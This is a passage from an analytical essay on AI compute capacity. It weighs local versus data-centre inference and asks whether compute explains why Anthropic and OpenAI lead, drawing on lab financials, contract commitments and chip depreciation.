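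Personal hardware is also inefficient, because it serves one person at a time. Suppose an RTX 5090 runs a 32-billion-parameter model that fills 16 gigabytes. The card has to read the whole model for each token, so its memory bandwidth of 1.79 terabytes a second limits it to about 112 tokens a second. At its full power of 575 watts, it uses about 5 joules per token. A GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, uses about 0.4 joules per token with short prompts. The owner of the card may not care, since the electricity for a million tokens would cost only about 25 cents at American household prices.

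Agents are a worse fit for users' own devices. The median call in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had 119,000 tokens of context. The cache for that much context takes about 4 gigabytes in Kimi's compressed format, which fits on the card beside the small model, but 39 gigabytes in the layout of Llama 2 70B, which is more than the card's entire memory. Running 20 agents at once requires 20 caches. A data centre can hold thousands, and it can give one customer's memory to another while the first customer's agent waits.

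### How much demand could leave?

Let $s$ be the share of all tokens that come from simple chat, $c$ the fraction of that chat that local models can handle, and $r$ the capacity a chat token takes compared with any other token. The share of data-centre capacity that could move to personal devices is then

$$\frac{c\,s\,r}{s\,r + (1-s)}$$

This estimate uses $s = 0.5$, because a little under half of tokens on OpenRouter came from uses other than programming in late 2025, and $c = 0.8$, from the Stanford results. If all tokens need equal capacity, 40% of the work could move. If chat needs only a third as much capacity per token, because it runs on smaller models, 20% could move. These are guesses, and $s$ is probably higher outside OpenRouter.

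Far less work is likely to move soon than could. Many people use AI on phones that can't run a good model, and others like having their conversations on every device. If a third of the eligible work moved, data centres would lose roughly 7 to 13% of their load, equal to only a few months of growth at recent rates. The share that could move also shrinks as agents spread. If demand from agents grew fivefold in a year and demand from chat doubled, chat would fall from half of all tokens to 29%.

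## Has capacity decided which AI companies lead?

Capacity alone has not decided which AI companies lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best models, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI ranked first in compute and Anthropic third. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, although it began 2026 with about two thirds as much compute. When Anthropic ran short of chips, it bought more at high prices. This cut its profits, but it stayed ahead.

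### Do the labs with the most compute have the best models?

The table compares Epoch AI's December 2025 estimates with the labs' standing on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives both leaders a score of 174. That was a record, so the other three labs' best models must score lower.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Best model's score, November 2026 |
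|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 174 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | below 174 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 174 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | below 174 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | below 174 |

The two rankings agree fairly well. When each of the two leaders is compared with each of the other labs, the leader has more compute in five of the six pairs. The exception is the pair of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

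With only five labs, though, this could easily be luck. If compute had nothing to do with capability, the two leaders would match the compute ranking at least this well one time in five. Even having the same two labs lead in both compute and capability would happen by chance one time in ten.

The estimates are also too uncertain to rank every lab. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta's lab may have had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals would each be roughly 25% higher if they included the chips that cloud companies use to run the two labs' models.

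The figures in the two columns are almost a year apart. The labs added a lot of compute in 2026, and some of it probably went into the models that earned these scores. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rented from SpaceX in May, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Anthropic's total in December and about half of SpaceXAI's. Anthropic could afford it because its models were selling well, so some of the compute was a result of success rather than a cause.

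Every lab in the table has more than half a million H100-equivalents, so the table can't show whether a lab needs a lot of compute to compete at all. Chinese labs have far less and have trailed by months. The companies' individual histories are more informative, because some had too little capacity and others had more than they could put to good use with their own models. For capacity to have been a moat, it had to be scarce, under the company's control, lasting and decisive.

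### Anthropic: too few chips and the fastest growth

Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results in November. The table combines figures from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. The first-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the second and third quarters.

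| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.3bn | $1.41 | –$1.7bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.06 | +$974m |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | –$567m |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching charitable donations. It said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Without the donation charges it would have made an operating profit, so the headline loss exaggerates how much the chip shortage hurt. The adjusted operating margin, a fairer measure which leaves out the donations and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

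About half of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter was for short-term capacity. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much extra it paid, but by Dylan Patel's figures SpaceX charged roughly twice the usual price per megawatt. If all the short-term compute cost twice as much as a long contract would have, the premium was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. By this rough estimate, ordering enough chips in advance would have saved Anthropic a lot of money, but it could afford the premium.

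Capacity doesn't explain most of Anthropic's earlier growth either. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year before. Its cost of serving customers rose only 135%, to $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic therefore earned about six times as much for each dollar it spent on serving customers, which would have been impossible if revenue could only grow as fast as capacity. Better models that customers would pay more for, more efficient software and fuller use of its servers could all have contributed.

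Growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. OpenAI's Astra model impressed people, while several of Anthropic's Opus models did not. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that demand for products like Claude Code may be nearly saturated. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but growth would have been only about 52% without them.

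A shortage of chips may also have contributed. Compute spending rose 76% in the quarter, but if half of it bought chips at twice the normal price, capacity may have grown by as little as 31%. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab that runs out of compute can limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic has done at least the first and the third.

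Anthropic's main weakness in compute is its limited control over supply. It warned in the risk factors in its prospectus that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that competition for that compute is intense. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. They could put their own needs first, and they can learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Anthropic's main protection is software, built over years, that can move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. This makes it harder for any one supplier to exploit Anthropic's dependence.

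### OpenAI: more chips and slower growth

OpenAI told investors in an April memo that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and that this would hold it back. The first claim was probably right. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with its own 1.9. Epoch AI's early estimate relied partly on this figure, so it is not fully independent. But Anthropic's cloud bills also suggest it had less compute, since they came to just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025.

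The second claim has not held up so far. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about three-and-a-half-fold, from over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $70 billion in late November 2026, by Parekh's figures. Anthropic's grew from $9 billion to $81 billion. By August the technology press was calling OpenAI's growth disappointing, as in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026), though it was disappointing only in comparison with Anthropic's.

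OpenAI has kept betting on capacity. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and that the plan had reached $856 billion by July. It also lowered its projected cash burn to $278 billion, so it must have expected more income to cover the difference. Investors have been less enthusiastic. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, reports that OpenAI fell short of its fundraising goals, and 吕 reports that it cut the target for its latest round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

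Still, OpenAI serves about a billion people, most of whom pay nothing, and a lab with fewer chips might have had to turn many of them away. Its extra research compute may also have helped produce the models that caught up with Anthropic's in the autumn. OpenAI's compute passes the scarcity test, and its long contracts give it some control. But its lead in compute was not large enough to outweigh whatever Anthropic was doing better.

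### SpaceX: a landlord to its rival

SpaceXAI built its Colossus sites in Memphis very quickly, and at the end of 2025 they contained about 550,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX rented much of this capacity to Anthropic and some to Google, which suggests that owning chips is not enough to produce a leading model.

SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic is worth about $45 billion if it runs its full three years. By October the two companies had signed several more, which Forlini puts at up to $120.5 billion altogether. SpaceX must have expected to earn more from renting the chips to Anthropic than from using them for its own models. That fits Patel's argument that the lab with the most valuable models can outbid everyone else for compute. It also means the advantage came from the models, since SpaceX had the chips first.

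SpaceX controlled scarce chips and has made a great deal of money from them, but they did not give its own lab the lead. It may still try to take the lead with its remaining capacity, since it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

The arrangement helps Anthropic but also makes it dependent on SpaceX. According to the research firm PitchBook (2026), SpaceX can end the original agreement with only 90 days' notice, and an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. PitchBook still raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 after SpaceX disclosed the terms, partly because a contracted price is easier to analyse than a fluctuating one. The new score seems generous. Anthropic can easily afford $5 billion, but in a shortage it might not find another 300 megawatts within 90 days at any price.

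### Google and Meta: plenty of chips, no lead

Google has the strongest claim to a compute moat but has not used it to shut anyone out. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. That was nearly three times what OpenAI was using. Google designs its own chips and owns most of its data centres, so it meets the test of control more clearly than any other company here. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with agents.

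One reason is that DeepMind gets only part of Google's compute. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and YouTube recommendations. Google can't rent out the chips that DeepMind uses, and Anthropic alone has agreed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion.

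Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it profits if either lab does well. Its capacity is therefore a good business whoever leads, but that doesn't make it a barrier that protects Gemini. Google could try to create such a barrier by refusing to supply competitors, but it would give up a lot of revenue, and the competitors would buy from Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX instead.

Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some 2.3 million H100-equivalents, including chips that were not yet running. That was more than OpenAI rented. Meta's frontier lab used perhaps 1 million H100-equivalents, only 16% less than Anthropic by the median estimates. But in May Meta was still spending heavily to catch up.

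Meta and Anthropic have similar compute and very different results, which makes them the closest thing in this group to a controlled comparison. The comparison is still a poor one because Meta only began to prioritise its frontier lab in late 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg promised it "industry-leading levels of compute" and offered researchers enormous pay packages. A company can reassign chips within weeks, but a new team probably needs much longer to learn to use them well. If Meta's models are still behind in another year or two, that will be much stronger evidence that compute is not decisive.

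### When a barrier becomes a bill

Anthropic has responded to its shortage by signing long-term contracts. By early November its purchase and lease commitments came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Such contracts can keep rivals out by reserving chips and power that a competitor would otherwise have bought, and by locking in a lower price than the competitor has to pay for whatever is left. But Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, though the contracts include some exceptions.

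Anthropic's customers have not made comparable commitments. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. To narrow this gap, Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

How much does it have to sell? Using the early November figures, $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. A further $378 billion or so falls due between then and the end of 2030:

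$$\frac{\$447.5\text{bn} - \$69.8\text{bn}}{3.25 \text{ years}} \approx \$116 \text{ billion a year}$$

If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to pay this, about two and a half times its annualised revenue in November. It would get there quickly at its recent pace, having grown ninefold in eleven months, but it expects its growth to slow. If competition halved the price of its tokens and customers didn't use more of them, its revenue would halve while its compute bill stayed the same, and it would need to double its sales to recover.

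About $213.8 billion of the total comes from agreements that one side can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing. This gives Anthropic a way out of some contracts, but it also means that some of the capacity may never arrive. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

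MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) cites PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, who would lower his valuation of Anthropic from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. Anthropic's spending would be about that threshold if all the payments without a fixed value fell due by then. Losing about a tenth of the company's value would be painful for shareholders but would not come close to ruining the company.

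Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. That is sensible only if its forecasts are good. Anthropic's revenue has exceeded its expectations so far, and a company can't learn much about its worst cases from unexpectedly strong results.

### How fast do chips lose value?

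A long contract protects a lab only while its price is below what latecomers pay. Suppose a lab signs for five years at a fixed price, when short-term compute costs $m$ times as much. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If short-term prices fall in line with that, the contract stops being a bargain after

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln 1.3} \text{ years}$$

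The last column below adds up five yearly payments at the falling short-term price. The contract costs 5 units over the same period.

| Short-term price at the start | Contract stays cheaper for | Short-term cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the contract price | 2.6 years | 6.3 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 4.7 |
| The same | 0 years | 3.2 |

With the twofold premium Anthropic seems to have paid SpaceX, a long contract is well worth signing. It gives the lab an advantage for more than two years, then a growing disadvantage as newcomers rent better chips for less. If the shortage ended soon after the lab signed, it would be overpaying for almost the whole contract. A lab that used only half of its contracted capacity would also pay twice as much per unit used, which would eliminate the entire advantage in the first row from day one.

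The 30% figure is debatable. Owners spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so a $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three. Critics say the big cloud companies overestimate how long their chips will last, which makes their profits look higher than they are. The companies reply that their old chips are still busy.

Both sides have evidence. Rents for a unit of computing have not fallen since 2024, which suggests that older chips have held their value well. But a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, which suggests that older chips should have lost most of their value. The most likely explanation is the shortage, because buyers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones. If so, today's rents are a poor guide to what a chip will earn once supply catches up, and the critics' case will look stronger then.

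Anthropic is taking on more of this risk. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years at a total cost of $125.2 billion. This makes Anthropic less dependent on suppliers who are also competitors, and it expects the capacity to be cheaper than short-term compute. But if the equipment becomes outdated during the lease, Anthropic will have to keep paying for it, whereas a lab renting by the month could stop.

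### What else could explain who leads?

If compute doesn't explain Anthropic's rise, research skill is the obvious candidate. Anthropic matched OpenAI's best score after starting the year with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, and it beat Meta with roughly the same compute as Meta. Jared Kaplan's account of small final training runs and unpublished methods also fits this explanation. But nobody measures skill directly. It is inferred from whatever the measurable factors don't explain, which may include luck, good timing or an early decision to concentrate on coding.

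Customers are a second possible explanation. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. They pay by the token, so an agent that does more work brings in more money, whereas extra use by OpenAI's free users mainly adds cost. Anthropic could therefore get more revenue from the same chips. But these customers can leave quickly, and if Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, a few unpopular models slowed their spending within months.

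Using a model also produces data. A lab that sees millions of coding sessions can learn where its agents fail and train the next model on those cases. This would favour whoever has the most customers doing difficult work. The number of users seems to matter less, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all reach far more people than Anthropic does. None of the companies has disclosed how much such data improves its models, so this remains a plausible guess.

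At the end of June, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic, according to Williams. By September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the following year's compute commitments twice. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share sale that was to raise at least $56 billion more. A lab with this much money can respond to a chip shortage by spending more, while a poorer one would have had to turn customers away.

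Cash can't be the original cause, though. Google and Meta have had plenty for years, and by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic in October still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Investors funded Anthropic because its models were selling, and the money then let it get compute on terms that a less successful lab could not have met.

Compute may matter more if it can replace research skill. Anthropic warned in November that it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. 吕 describes this as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model meets the definition. If models take over much of the research, a lab with twice as many chips could run twice as many artificial researchers, and a rival could no longer make up the difference by hiring better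 people. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making automated research Anthropic's core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.
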